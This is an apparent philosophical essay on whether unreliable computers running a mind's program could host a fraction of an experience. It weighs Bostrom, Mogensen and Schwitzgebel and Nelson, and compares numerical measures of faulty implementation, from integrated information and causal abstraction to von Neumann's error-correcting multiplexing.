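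Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, relies on phenomenal holism, the view that any component of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to a total experience. If that is right, her hearing has no quantity of its own, and we need to determine only the quantity of the total experience. Mogensen points out that holism explains why everything a person experiences at one moment belongs together, but he grants that it is controversial and that some neuroscience counts against it. On Victor Lamme's theory, for example, activity within regions at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If Lamme is right, different parts of one mind could perhaps exist in different quantities.

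Even when all the gates are equally reliable, a fragment that depends on 1,000 gate operations is much less likely to run without error than one that depends on 100. If we judge a fragment by how reliably the whole of it runs, large fragments are lost first as the gates get noisier. A patch of colour might survive when a whole scene does not, and the middle of the series would look like a loss of fragments after all. Bostrom avoids this by tying the quantity of experience to the determinacy of the individual components, which is the same for large and small fragments. He does not argue for that choice, though his account of the middle of the series depends on it.

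### Gradual causes and sudden effects

Bostrom also assumes that if the physical basis of an experience changes gradually, the experience must change gradually too. Gradual causes do not always have gradual effects, since a beam may bend slowly under a growing load and then snap. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, reply that, outside quantum physics, even these changes are not perfectly sharp. If we look closely enough at freezing water or a snapping beam, we find intermediate states.

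Schwitzgebel and Nelson's argument uses a system that starts without a brain and changes, in steps as small as we like, into one that clearly has a brain and is conscious. Either the system is conscious all along, or it never is, or it becomes conscious at one exact step, or the change is not sharp. Bostrom's series from noise to determinism presents the same four options. Someone who thinks that only the trace matters would expect every machine in the series to be conscious on its lucky runs, and someone who rejects computationalism can say that none of the machines is ever conscious. Everyone else has to choose between a sharp change and a gradual one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson stress that a defender of sharp changes must make the strong claim that no series of this kind, for any system, contains even one intermediate or indeterminate case.

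They accept that some things can change number abruptly. If someone writes down the sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} and then erases the 1 from the first and the 4 from the second, two sets become one. The sets merge at the exact moment when the last difference between them disappears. A computationalist might hope that minds work this way, since computations are abstract objects too, but in Bostrom's series the only comparable moment comes at the end, when the last correlation between a gate's inputs and outputs disappears. A sharp line there would mean that every machine even slightly better than pure noise had a whole mind.

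If Bostrom is right, raising a machine's error rate during an error-free second could reduce the amount of experience from 0.99 to 0.98, whereas with a threshold the mind might vanish. Anyone who objected to the threshold because experience should not depend on errors that never happen has the same objection to this smaller loss.

### A hidden line, an indeterminate case or a fraction

Even if the machines in the middle of the series are not clearly one thing or the other, it does not follow that they have fractional minds. There are at least two other ways to understand them.

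Epistemicists about vagueness, such as Timothy Williamson, think that a word like "heap" has a sharp boundary that we can never locate. On this view, every machine either has the experience or lacks it, and we don't know where the change comes. Bostrom says in a footnote that his view is compatible with epistemicism. There may be a sharp answer to whether a system has any experience, as there may be to whether there is a stick on the table, but the amount of experience can still vary, just as sticks vary in length.

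Mogensen offers an analogy that makes a hidden line easier to accept. Imagine that someone writes "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" again and again down a page, pressing more and more lightly until the pencil leaves no sentence at all. The sentences get fainter, but every legible one still describes the socks as bright yellow. Similarly, the physical basis of an experience might deteriorate while the experience keeps all its detail until it suddenly stops. The analogy shows that such an ending is intelligible. But Mogensen is concerned with a brain whose neurons are replaced one by one, where it may be vague what counts as a brain. For an unreliable computer, a defender of the hidden line would still have to believe that some exact error rate matters, even if nobody can discover it.

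Bostrom discusses Chalmers's fading qualia argument. Chalmers imagines Joe, some of whose neurons have been replaced by silicon parts that do the same job. If silicon could not support experience, Joe's bright reds might have faded to a tepid pink, yet he would still sincerely report bright red, because his brain's organisation is unchanged. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience, and concludes that silicon preserves it. In a similar case, John Searle imagines a patient who goes blind and listens in horror as his own voice says that he sees a red object. Bostrom points out that both accounts involve a change in the quality of experience. If only the quantity of Joe's experience falls, his reds stay as bright as ever, and there is no fading for him to overlook. This weakens Chalmers's argument, although his conclusion may still be true.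 Anyone who uses this reply must also explain why silicon would reduce the quantity, since Joe's silicon parts, unlike the gates in Bostrom's series, are perfectly reliable.

Mogensen replies to Bostrom by asking what happens at the other points in the series, and in particular whether the quality stays the same until the quantity is exactly zero. If it does, a rich and detailed experience suddenly disappears. Chalmers rejects such sudden disappearances, and Bostrom does not object to this. Bostrom could answer that an experience whose quantity is almost zero has almost disappeared already. An evaporating puddle is water to the last drop, yet the water does not vanish suddenly. This seems a fair answer only if one already accepts that the quantity of an experience can be less than one.

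The other alternative is indeterminacy, where for some machines there is no fact about whether they run the program. Bostrom allows this, and suggests that we could then replace our ordinary concept of a mind, which is too imprecise for these cases, with a more precise one that permits fractions and lets us state determinate truths about them. This is a considerable concession, because saying that a machine has 0.85 of a mind would then reflect a way of speaking that we chose, and could have chosen differently, rather than something we discovered.

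Mogensen prefers indeterminacy with degrees of truth. There are many acceptable ways to make a vague word precise, and a statement is truer if it comes out true on more of them. Suppose every cut-off between 90% and 100% is an acceptable meaning of "reliable enough" and all count equally. A machine whose gates are right 98.5% of the time meets 85% of the cut-offs, so it is true to degree 0.85 that the machine has a mind.

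The number is the same as Bostrom's, but it means something different, as we can see by adding a second machine just like the first. If minds come in fractions, there are now presumably 1.7 of them. If 0.85 is instead the degree to which it is true that a machine has a mind, both machines pass or fail together whichever cut-off we choose. There are then either two minds or none, and it is still true only to degree 0.85 that there is any mind at all. Mogensen makes the same point about Bostrom's comparison with duplicate brains. "Someone is in pain" is no truer when two people are in pain than when one is. So Bostrom cannot support a fractional quantity of experience just by showing that it is a matter of degree whether a machine runs a program.

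Schwitzgebel and Nelson draw the same distinction. The number of conscious subjects could be intermediate, such as exactly 0.3589, without being indeterminate, or it could be indeterminate without being any number between zero and one. They list Bostrom's paper among those with similar views, but they claim only that at least one of these is possible. That claim is weaker than the one Bostrom needs, and their argument from small steps does not show which of the two is possible.

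### Imagining part of an experience

A common objection to fractional minds is that nobody can conceive of one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson put the objection this way: "A half-something is already a something, unless it is nothing." Their example is Proust's Marcel, who is tasting a madeleine, feeling the warmth of his tea and remembering his childhood in Combray. If he loses the taste and the warmth, he still has the memory. If the memory is reduced to the glimmer of a night-light, and then even that becomes vague, he is still having an experience. However little remains, it is still an experience, until the next step leaves none.

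They reply that no one could do what the objection requires. We normally imagine what something is like by producing one definite experience in our own minds, and a borderline case of consciousness is by definition not one definite experience. Schwitzgebel's *Borderline consciousness* (2023) similarly argues that borderline cases are inconceivable only if the standard for conceiving them is too demanding. A creature that often passed through such states might have its own word for them, and might recall them in states that were themselves borderline. Our inability to imagine them would then be a limit of human imagination, as it is with a bat's echolocation.

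This is a reasonable defence of borderline consciousness, but it does not fit Bostrom's fractions well. If he is right, 0.85 of Marcel's experience has a definite character, the same as that of the whole experience, so it is as easy to imagine from the inside as tea and cake. Marcel's case does not count against Bostrom either, because removing the taste and then the warmth removes fragments of the experience, and Bostrom agrees that this does not produce fractions. It is hard, however, to conceive that an experience with its full character could amount to less than one experience.

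Even if consciousness comes in degrees in other ways, that doesn't settle whether experience comes in fractions. Lee (2022) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of it is correct, but that most theories imply that it does. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, defend the phrase "more conscious than" against philosophers who think it makes no sense. If they are right, nobody can reject fractions merely because "conscious" never admits of degrees. But when we say that a person is more conscious than a newborn, or than someone falling asleep, we are usually comparing experiences that also differ in quality, so Bostrom chooses not to rely on infants, animals or the drift into sleep.

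Bostrom's best reply is the comparison with duplicates. Nobody can tell from the inside whether an exact copy of their brain exists somewhere else, yet if it does, there is twice as much of their experience. A difference in quantity therefore need not be one that anybody can feel, which answers the complaint that a fraction makes no difference to the person who has it. But the comparison does not show that quantities below one exist, because some things that we can count have no halves in the relevant sense. There can be one contract or two identical ones, but a contract that a court might or might not enforce is not half a contract. Duplication shows that experiences are countable, but Bostrom also needs the claim that their quantity can vary continuously, as length does.

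Bostrom argues for that claim on the grounds that reliability varies continuously and the experience should vary with it. But a continuous quantity must also have some definite value for each machine. Schwitzgebel and Nelson report that the philosophers they talk to are usually more willing to accept indeterminate numbers of subjects than fractional ones, and they see some reason for this. They imagine a theory of consciousness on which a system of size 1,000 clearly has no subject, one of size 2,000 clearly has one, and everything between them is determinately intermediate. Even then, the theory would not tell us whether the number of subjects rises linearly, logarithmically or along an S-shaped curve. They say it is not obvious what would make a system 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction.

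## Ways of putting a number on faulty implementation

If Bostrom is right that experience comes in fractions, every faulty machine produces a definite amount of it, but he gives no formula for that amount. He writes only that it falls smoothly from one to zero as the components go from fully deterministic to pure noise, and he doesn't specify an error rate that would produce his 0.85 of a mind.

Many formulas could put a number on faulty implementation. Researchers have published several measures that could be adapted, but of those discussed below, only integrated information began as a measure of how much consciousness a system has. The others were developed for purposes such as judging a climate model or explaining a neural network. The simplest measures, and all calculations below without a cited source, are illustrations that do not come from the literature.

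### Four scores for one gate

We can score Bostrom's AND gate, with its error rate of 0.01, in at least four ways.

- Accuracy is the probability that the gate gives the right output on one step, which is 0.99.
- Dependence is the chance that the gate outputs 1 when it should, minus the chance that it outputs 1 when it should output 0. Here that is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, or 1 − 2ε.
- Information share compares how much the gate's output reveals about its inputs with how much a perfect gate's output would reveal. If the four possible pairs of inputs come up equally often, a perfect AND gate's output carries 0.811 bits of information about them. The unreliable gate's output has an uncertainty of 0.819 bits, but 0.081 of those bits are noise, which leaves 0.738. The share is 0.738 / 0.811, or 0.91.
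- Run probability is the chance of n steps without an error, (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 steps it is 0.37.

The table applies the same scores to some other gates, again with all pairs of inputs equally common.

| Gate | Accuracy | Dependence | Information share | Run probability, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AND gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bostrom's gate, ε = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
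| Always outputs 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Always outputs the opposite of AND | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Bostrom's 0.85 of a mind could describe hardware whose error rate varies by a factor of nearly 100, depending on which score is used. An AND gate scores 0.85 on accuracy if it errs 15% of the time, on dependence if it errs 7.5% of the time, and on information share if it errs about 1.9% of the time. To have a run probability of 0.85 over 100 steps, it can err only 0.16% of the time.

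Accuracy is the easiest measure to reject. A coin scores 0.5 although it computes nothing, and a dead gate that always outputs 0 scores 0.75, because 0 is the right answer for three of the four pairs of inputs. Rescaling accuracy to 1 − 2ε gives the coin zero but the dead gate 0.5. Dependence gives both zero.

Information share also gives them zero, but it gives full marks to a gate that always outputs the opposite of AND, since anyone who knows the gate is inverted can learn as much from its output as from a working gate's. This score is partly defensible, because the machine would work perfectly if the rest of it read that gate's 0 as 1 and its 1 as 0, and Chalmers's definition of implementation would allow that relabelling. But if nothing else changes, the gate is wrong every time.

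Dependence therefore seems the best of the four scores for a single gate, and it fits another of Bostrom's examples. His gate follows its rule 95% of the time and otherwise picks an output at random. If it picks by a fair coin, its dependence is 0.95, which is the share of steps on which its reliable core was working. But a gate with a reversing device can give outputs with the same probabilities while its core works on 97.5% of steps, which matches its accuracy rather than its dependence. If a gate has no core, we have no reason to prefer either score.

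Even if we agree that a perfect gate must score 1 and a coin 0, the dependence, its square and its square root all satisfy both conditions. Near perfection, the information share of an AND gate falls much faster than its dependence. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the information share has fallen by 1.3% and the dependence by 0.2%. The idea of a fraction of an experience doesn't determine which curve is correct.

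### From gates to machines

The scores have further problems when we apply them to a whole machine. Run probability falls towards zero as the machine gets bigger or runs for longer. At an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, a computation of 10¹⁷ operations contains 100 errors on average, so its run probability is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Emulating a mouse brain takes an estimated 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the emulation would perform that many operations in about 17 minutes. It would be very odd if the emulated mouse had almost no experience in that time, when all but one in 10¹⁵ of its operations were correct.

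Run probability also falls as a run gets longer. Bostrom's gate scores about 0.6 over 50 steps and 0.37 over 100, so adding 50 steps to a 50-step run would reduce the quantity assigned to the first 50. We could avoid this by taking the nth root of the score for a run of n steps, but the result is just the accuracy again.

Dependence has a similar problem with chains. Suppose a bit passes through a series of copying gates, each with a dependence of 0.98. The dependence of the last output on the first input is the product of these values, so it is 0.82 after ten gates and 0.13 after 100. The 100-gate chain scores 0.13 if we treat it as one component, but 0.98 if we treat each gate as a component and take the average.

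Dividing a system into smaller components can also raise the average without any physical change. If a noisy wire has a dependence of 0.98 from end to end and we count it as ten shorter wires, each has a dependence of about 0.998, and the average approaches 1 as we divide the wire more finely. Multiplying the scores of the parts avoids this, because the product is 0.98 however we divide the wire. But the product shrinks toward zero as the system grows, just as run probability does. Bostrom ties the quantity of experience to individual components, so he would need a rule for what counts as one. A logic gate is a natural choice for an engineer, but it consists of several transistors that can fail separately. The choice matters even more for machines that correct their own errors, because their parts can be much less reliable than the whole.

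### Permanent faults and the rule table

An error rate is a poor description of a permanent fault, because the component is always wrong for some inputs and always right for the others. The obvious alternative is the share of the machine's rules that are still correct. We can count all the rules, or only those that the machine used on the run in question. The two-bit counter, with eight rules, shows how far apart these can be on a run of four counts from 00:

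| Counter | All eight rules | Rules used on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 |
| AND gate never carries | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| AND gate carries on "hold" when the low bit is 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Counts up whatever anyone presses | 0.5 | 1 |

Choosing between the first and last columns of scores raises the dispute over counterfactual robustness again. Chalmers's definition requires the first column, while Maudlin's and Bishop's arguments make the last one relevant. We can apply both scores to Bishop's argument about deleting a program's unused branches. As we delete the counter's four "hold" rules one at a time, its score over all the rules falls from 1 to 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5, while its score over the rules it used stays at 1.

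Both columns give absurd results in extreme cases. If a machine with 1,000 bits of memory made the wrong transition at every step for a century, but would have made the right one from every other state, its score over all the rules would still be within about 3 × 10⁻²⁸³ of 1. A recording that can only replay one run scores 1 on the rules it used.

One compromise would be to weight each rule by how often the machine is likely to use it. A dormant fault in a circuit for recognising tunes would then count, but less than a fault in the circuits for vision. But the weights would depend on the machine's surroundings. If the emulated person moved to a place without music, her score would rise even if her hardware stayed the same.

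The score also depends on whether we count rules for the whole machine or for each part. The counter's three gates have four rules each, and the gate that wrongly carries on "hold" breaks one of the 12, so counting by gate gives a score of 0.92 instead of 0.75. The difference can be much greater in a large machine. Suppose that 100 gates out of a million each give the wrong output for one of their four pairs of inputs, and that their inputs vary independently. Then 99.9975% of the rules are right if we count gate by gate, but only about 3 in 10 trillion are right if we count by whole states, because nearly every state triggers at least one of the faults.

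### Effective information

Effective information gives one published answer to the question of which transitions to count. It measures how much a system's present state determines its next one. To calculate it, we imagine setting the system to each of its N possible states equally often and see how much information the next state carries about the one we chose. *Emergence as the conversion of information* gives it as

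effective information = determinism − degeneracy.

Determinism is log₂ N, where N is the number of states, minus the average uncertainty about the next state. Degeneracy measures how far different states lead to the same next state. The calculation gives every state equal weight, so unused rules count, as Chalmers argues they should.

The information share in the table of gates is a version of this measure, since it also varies the inputs evenly. Bostrom's gate has an effective information of 0.738 bits. With its input held at "count", a perfect two-bit counter has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because each of its four states has its own successor. If each of its three gates has an error rate of 0.01, the counter loses 0.081 bits through errors in the low bit and 0.140 through errors in the high bit, which can go wrong in two ways, leaving 1.779 bits.

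A system can score higher simply because it has more states. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of the field, describes correcting for this by dividing the score by log₂ N, where N is the number of states, to give a coefficient between 0 and 1. The noisy counter's coefficient is 0.89.

Effective information does not work as a degree of implementation when faults are permanent. On "count", the counter whose AND gate never carries goes from 00 to 01 and back, and from 10 to 11 and back. Every state still has its own successor, so the broken counter scores the full 2 bits even though it cannot count past one. A circuit that correctly resets any state to 00 scores zero, because its next state carries no information about the one before. Effective information therefore measures how definite a system's causal structure is, not whether it is the right one.

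Researchers use the measure mainly to compare descriptions of the same system at different scales. Erik Hoel and colleagues showed that a coarse description can have more cause-effect power than a detailed one, mainly because grouping states removes indeterminism and degeneracy. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) tested a range of measures of causation and found this effect in all of them. The effect was larger when the detailed description was noisier. So a faulty machine has a different score at each level of description, and anyone applying the score to minds must say which level matters.

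### What noise does to integrated information

Integrated information theory uses a measure related to effective information to quantify how much consciousness a system has. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), an early version of the theory, Giulio Tononi considers every way of dividing a system into two parts and measures the effective information between them. The system's capacity to integrate information is set by the division across which the least information flows, its "weakest link". A digital camera's sensor scores zero, because changing the state of some photodiodes makes no difference to the others.

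There is no single formula for integrated information. According to *Measuring Integrated Information*, the candidate measures share the search for a weakest link but differ in what they calculate across it, such as mutual information or how well one could decode past states from present ones. In version 4.0 of the theory, as *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) sets it out, the effect side of the measure for a system in state s is

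φₑ = p(s′ | s) × log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s) ],

with negative values set to zero. Here s′ is the next state that the system specifies, p is its probability in the intact system, and p_cut is its probability after we sever certain connections. There is a similar formula for causes, and the theory takes the smaller of the two values.

Noise lowers φₑ in a system of two units that each copy the other's last state. If the units are perfect, the right next state has probability 1, and severing one connection lowers this to 0.5, so φₑ for that cut is 1. If each unit has an error rate of 0.01, the two probabilities are 0.9801 and 0.495, and φₑ is 0.97.

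The loss grows with the size of the system, because the probability at the front of the formula is for the whole next state and shrinks with every unreliable unit we add. In a ring of 100 units, each copying its neighbour with an error rate of 0.01, severing one connection gives a φₑ of 0.36 instead of 1. In a ring of 1,000, it gives about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Run probability collapses in the same way as steps are added, but here the collapse comes from adding units and happens within a single step.

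Published examples are mostly consistent with this. *System Integrated Information* (2022) compares small networks and finds that making one unit indeterministic reduces the information that the whole system specifies. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (2016) raises the noise in a small network step by step and finds that integrated information falls. The noise most weakens high-order mechanisms, in which several elements act jointly. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* concludes that a large system can reach high values of integrated information only if its units interact very effectively, with little indeterminism.

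*Integrated Information and Metastability in Systems of Coupled Oscillators* (2016) reports that flipping 5% of the bits in a recording of a simulation reduced its measured integrated information by 70%. The simulation itself ran without errors, so the result shows how sensitive the measurement is to bad data. It is not evidence that a system with 5% errors would have 70% less consciousness.

We also can't assume that more noise always lowers the score. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026) adds intrinsic differentiation to the measure, which concerns the range of alternative states available to the system. According to *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026), the revised measure is limited by the weaker of differentiation and specification, where specification is how far the system raises the probability of one particular state. If noise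 weakens specification, the score falls only when specification is the weaker of the two.

Someone who accepts integrated information theory therefore has, at least in principle, a numerical answer to how noise affects consciousness. But the theory does not fill the gap in Bostrom's account. A machine's score depends on its hardware's causal structure and not on its program, so the score does not measure how well the machine runs its target computation. In the theory, noise also limits how rich the structure of an experience can be, whereas Bostrom's quantity was supposed to fall while the experience stayed exactly the same.

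### How far a noisy machine is from its target

The other approach measures how far a machine's behavior is from what the target computation requires. Computer scientists who study probabilistic systems have a standard method for this, approximate bisimulation. Two machines are bisimilar if we can pair up their states so that, from any two paired states, they have the same chances of moving to matching states. They are approximately bisimilar, to within δ, if those chances never differ by more than δ.

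Bostrom's gate is within 0.01 of a perfect AND gate. A machine with 1,000 components that each err independently one time in 1,000 is only within 0.63 of its target, because at least one component errs in 63% of steps. If we instead compare entire runs of 100 steps, the possible traces of Bostrom's gate differ from those of a perfect one by 0.63, which is 1 minus the run probability. So we again have to choose between a score per step, which depends on how we divide the machine, and a score per run, which gets much worse as the run gets longer.

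*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) develops a more flexible distance between causal models in science. In its El Niño example, a detailed model describes the wind and sea temperature at many places in the Pacific, and a simple model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern. After an intervention on the wind, we can run the detailed model and summarise the temperatures it predicts, or summarise the wind first and run the simple model. If the two routes always give the same result, the simple model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one. Otherwise, the distance between the models is the largest difference that any allowed intervention can produce. When the models include chance, the distance is the largest expected difference.

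If we count a wrong output as a difference of 1, Bostrom's gate is at a distance of 0.01 from a perfect AND gate, whichever inputs we choose. The gate that carries on "hold" is at a distance of 1, the maximum, because one pair of inputs always makes it fail. But the definition includes a list of allowed interventions, and if we leave "hold" off that list, the same gate is at a distance of zero. On this measure, the dispute about unused rules is about which interventions to allow.

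Beckers and colleagues also argue against always using the worst case, and allow a version that weights each detailed way of carrying out an intervention by how likely it is. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F does not expect one corner to be superheated and the rest frozen, even if the average is 70°F.

Their account leaves open how to measure the difference between two states, because that depends on what the model's user cares about. They imagine a model that includes people's gender and height, one researcher who only wants to predict gender accurately, and another who only wants to predict height accurately. The choice of measure matters a great deal for numbers in a computer. Suppose part of an emulation stores a number from 0 to 255 in eight bits, and on 1% of steps a randomly chosen bit flips. The expected difference is only 0.32, but on one step in 400 the number is wrong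 by 64 or more.

For a climate model, the user can decide which of these errors to worry about. For an emulated mind, the distance would have to depend on how much each error changes experience. An error in the last digit of a neuron's voltage should presumably count for almost nothing, and an error that makes the neuron fire should count for more. To set the weights properly, we would need a theory of which computational differences change an experience, and by how much.

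### Swapping values inside the machine

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, bring causal abstraction to the question of implementation itself. They aim to make precise Chalmers's idea that a system's causal structure should mirror the structure of the computation. In their notation, a physical system L implements a computation H if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

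Here i is an intervention on the physical system, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the computation, and τ translates physical states into computational ones. For every intervention the translation covers, running the altered system and then translating its state must give the same result as running the altered computation.

Strictly, the condition is all or nothing. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that almost follows an algorithm but gets one kind of input wrong. By their definition, it implements a different algorithm, with the mistake built in. They suggest that the original algorithm may still explain the network better, either because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct the mistake. A faulty emulation could then count as running the original mind's computation with errors, if the rest of the emulation worked to correct them.

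Researchers measure partial success with interchange interventions, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines as fixing some of a system's variables at the values they would have had with a different input. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A network with two hidden units computes AND perfectly. We suspect that the first unit stores the first input and the second unit stores the second. To test this, we can run the network on (0, 1) and replace the first unit's value with the one it has on (1, 1). If we are right, the network should now output 1, as if both inputs were 1. But the first unit changes from −0.34 to only 0.60. The network adds the two units and subtracts 1.8. The result, −0.26, is below zero, so the network outputs 0.

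The network gives the right answer to every ordinary input, but each unit holds a mixture of the two inputs, so they are not stored where we guessed. If we rotate the pair of values by 20 degrees, we recover the inputs exactly and every swap works.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a similar network is correct on all four inputs but fails on six of the 32 possible swaps, so its interchange-intervention accuracy is 81.25%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explicitly uses the measure for the degree to which an algorithm describes a network. This is the published measure closest to a degree of implementation, though it is meant for explaining trained networks, not for measuring how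 much of a mind they have.

On the two-bit counter, this measure behaves much like the simpler scores. If each gate has an error rate of 0.01 and we replace the carry on one step with the carry from another input, the counter reaches the correct state with probability 0.97. If each gate's output were a coin flip, the counter would still reach the correct state a quarter of the time, so the measure has the same flaw as accuracy. For the counter that wrongly carries on "hold", a quarter of the swaps go wrong if we draw them from all the inputs, but none do if we draw them only from inputs that include "count". The measure takes account of swaps that nobody performs during the run, but we have to choose which ones to include.

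### When any mapping is allowed

All of these comparisons need a mapping between the physical system and the computation. In the network that computes AND, a simple rotation was enough to turn failure into success. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm with no errors, given assumptions that they regard as reasonable.

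One assumption is that different inputs always produce different internal states, so the network never loses information about its input. Another is that every layer can produce every possible output, given suitable values. The set of possible inputs must also be countable, and the network must already solve the task and be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Sutter and colleagues then tested how far this works in practice. In one task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks one. The researchers used a flexible, trained mapping to match this algorithm perfectly to language models with random, untrained weights, which cannot do the task. In a second task, comparing pairs of objects, the most complicated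 mapping gave an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80% on a small untrained network. With simpler mappings, the accuracy rose only during training.

In effect, the mapping had learned to compute what the network could not. This is a modern form of Putnam's rock, a connection Geiger and colleagues make in their 2025 paper. The new version is in some ways stronger, because the match survives interventions on the network's internal states, whereas Putnam's mapping would not.

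The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. For one algorithm, which copied the first input, their mappings never got much above 50%. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so it does not directly apply to a faulty emulation that gives wrong answers. However, the experiments with untrained models suggest that mistakes are not much of an obstacle in practice.

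We could avoid the problem by allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones. Interpretability researchers usually do this, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof does not apply under this restriction. But they see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be, and some networks do seem to store information in non-linear ways. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that a network implements an algorithm under a contrived mapping, but they argue that only some mappings give explanations that help us predict what the network will do with new inputs. The suitable mappings may differ between brains and machines, and between tasks.

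This position is sensible for someone who wants to understand a neural network, but much harder for a computationalist about minds to accept. If every implementation counts, a large enough random network implements the computation of a mind about as well as a careful emulation does. If only explanatory implementations count, how much of a mind a machine has depends partly on what is useful to the people studying it, but the amount of pain in an emulation presumably doesn't depend on that.

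An emulation's engineers do at least choose a mapping in advance, under which a high voltage is a 1 and a low voltage is a 0. With that mapping, we can calculate any of the scores above for a faulty machine, and a better machine will usually get a better score. That is enough for engineers to compare two computers. To treat the score as an amount of experience, we would also have to show that the engineers' mapping is the one that matters for the mind, and that they chose the right score out of all those that agree about perfect machines and pure noise.

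## Error correction and the level at which errors are counted

Under the simplest mapping, each wire carries one bit, so a wrong voltage is a wrong bit. But a machine can also carry the same bit on many wires and compare them as it runs. The mapping then gives one value to the whole group, and a few bad wires do not change it. Such a machine's error rate is far lower if we count errors in the encoded bits than if we count them gate by gate. Each view's implications for faulty machines depend on which of these rates matters.

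### How voting preserves a bit

The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956, began with what errors do to a machine that has no protection. If a bit passes through a series of copying gates, each with error rate ε, the chance that it is wrong after n stages is

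½ − ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ.

At ε = 0.01, the probability of a wrong output after 100 stages is 43%, close to that of a coin toss. Von Neumann thought the problem with such results was more that they were irrelevant than that they were incorrect, since they hardly depend on the input.

He then introduced majority gates, which output whatever value at least two of their three inputs have. Suppose that at each stage a majority gate votes on three independent copies of the bit, each wrong with probability p. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the gate itself errs with probability ε, so the new error is

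ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

At ε = 0.01, a bit that starts out correct has a 1% chance of being wrong after one stage and about a 1.03% chance after three. The probability then stays there, whether the signal passes through 100 stages or a million. It can never fall below 1%, because nothing corrects the last gate's errors.

To see when this stops working, write p = ½ − d, where d is the bit's lead over a coin toss. The new lead is

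d′ = (1 − 2ε)(1.5d − 2d³).

When the lead is small, the vote multiplies it by about 1.5 and the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The lead can grow only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is more than 1, so ε must be below 1/6. At 1/6 or above, every vote shrinks the lead, however large, because the −2d³ term reduces it further. Below 1/6, the error settles at ½ − ½√((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)).

| Error rate ε | Chance of a wrong bit after 100 stages, no voting | Chance of a wrong bit in the long run, with voting |
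|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 43% | 1.03% |
| 0.05 | almost 50% | 5.9% |
| 0.10 | almost 50% | 14.6% |
| 0.15 | almost 50% | 31% |
| 1/6 or more | almost 50% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that the three copies are independent, which is expensive. Each copy needs three copies of its own at the stage before, so 100 stages require about 5 × 10⁴⁷ copies of the original bit. Von Neumann worked out that 160 stages would take more gates than he thought there were electrons in the universe. We could economise by keeping only three lines throughout and giving each its own vote on the same three. But if two lines go wrong on the same step, every later vote preserves the mistake. At ε = 0.01 this happens about three times in 10,000 stages, so the majority is wrong 2.9% of the time after 100 stages and almost half the time after 10,000. (The calculation for three lines is an illustration.)

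### Multiplexing and the exact thresholds

Von Neumann's better method, multiplexing, carries each bit on a bundle of perhaps thousands of lines. In his version, a bundle stands for 1 if at least 93% of its lines are on and for 0 if at most 7% are, and anything in between is a malfunction. One layer of gates carries out the operation, line by line, and further layers push the bundle back towards all on or all off. Between layers, the machine scrambles the order of the lines so that lines with a common source, which can carry the same error, do not feed the same gate.

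With ε = 0.005, an operation on bundles of 1,000 lines goes wrong about 3% of the time, but with 20,000 lines it goes wrong less than once in 10¹⁸ operations. Each gate in the original design then becomes 60,000 gates, three per line. Von Neumann considered this impractical for the technology of his time but not for a brain, whose nerves are also bundles of fibres. He found no clear answer to whether brains do anything similar. Warren McCulloch later recalled, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

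Multiplexing with NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, fails once the error rate ε reaches 0.0107, and von Neumann's full construction with triplicated gates needs ε below 0.0073. He said the second figure had no absolute significance. *Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise* (Pippenger 1988) contains the first proof that some error rates below one half make reliable computation impossible. The proof applies to all types of gate but does not give the exact limit.

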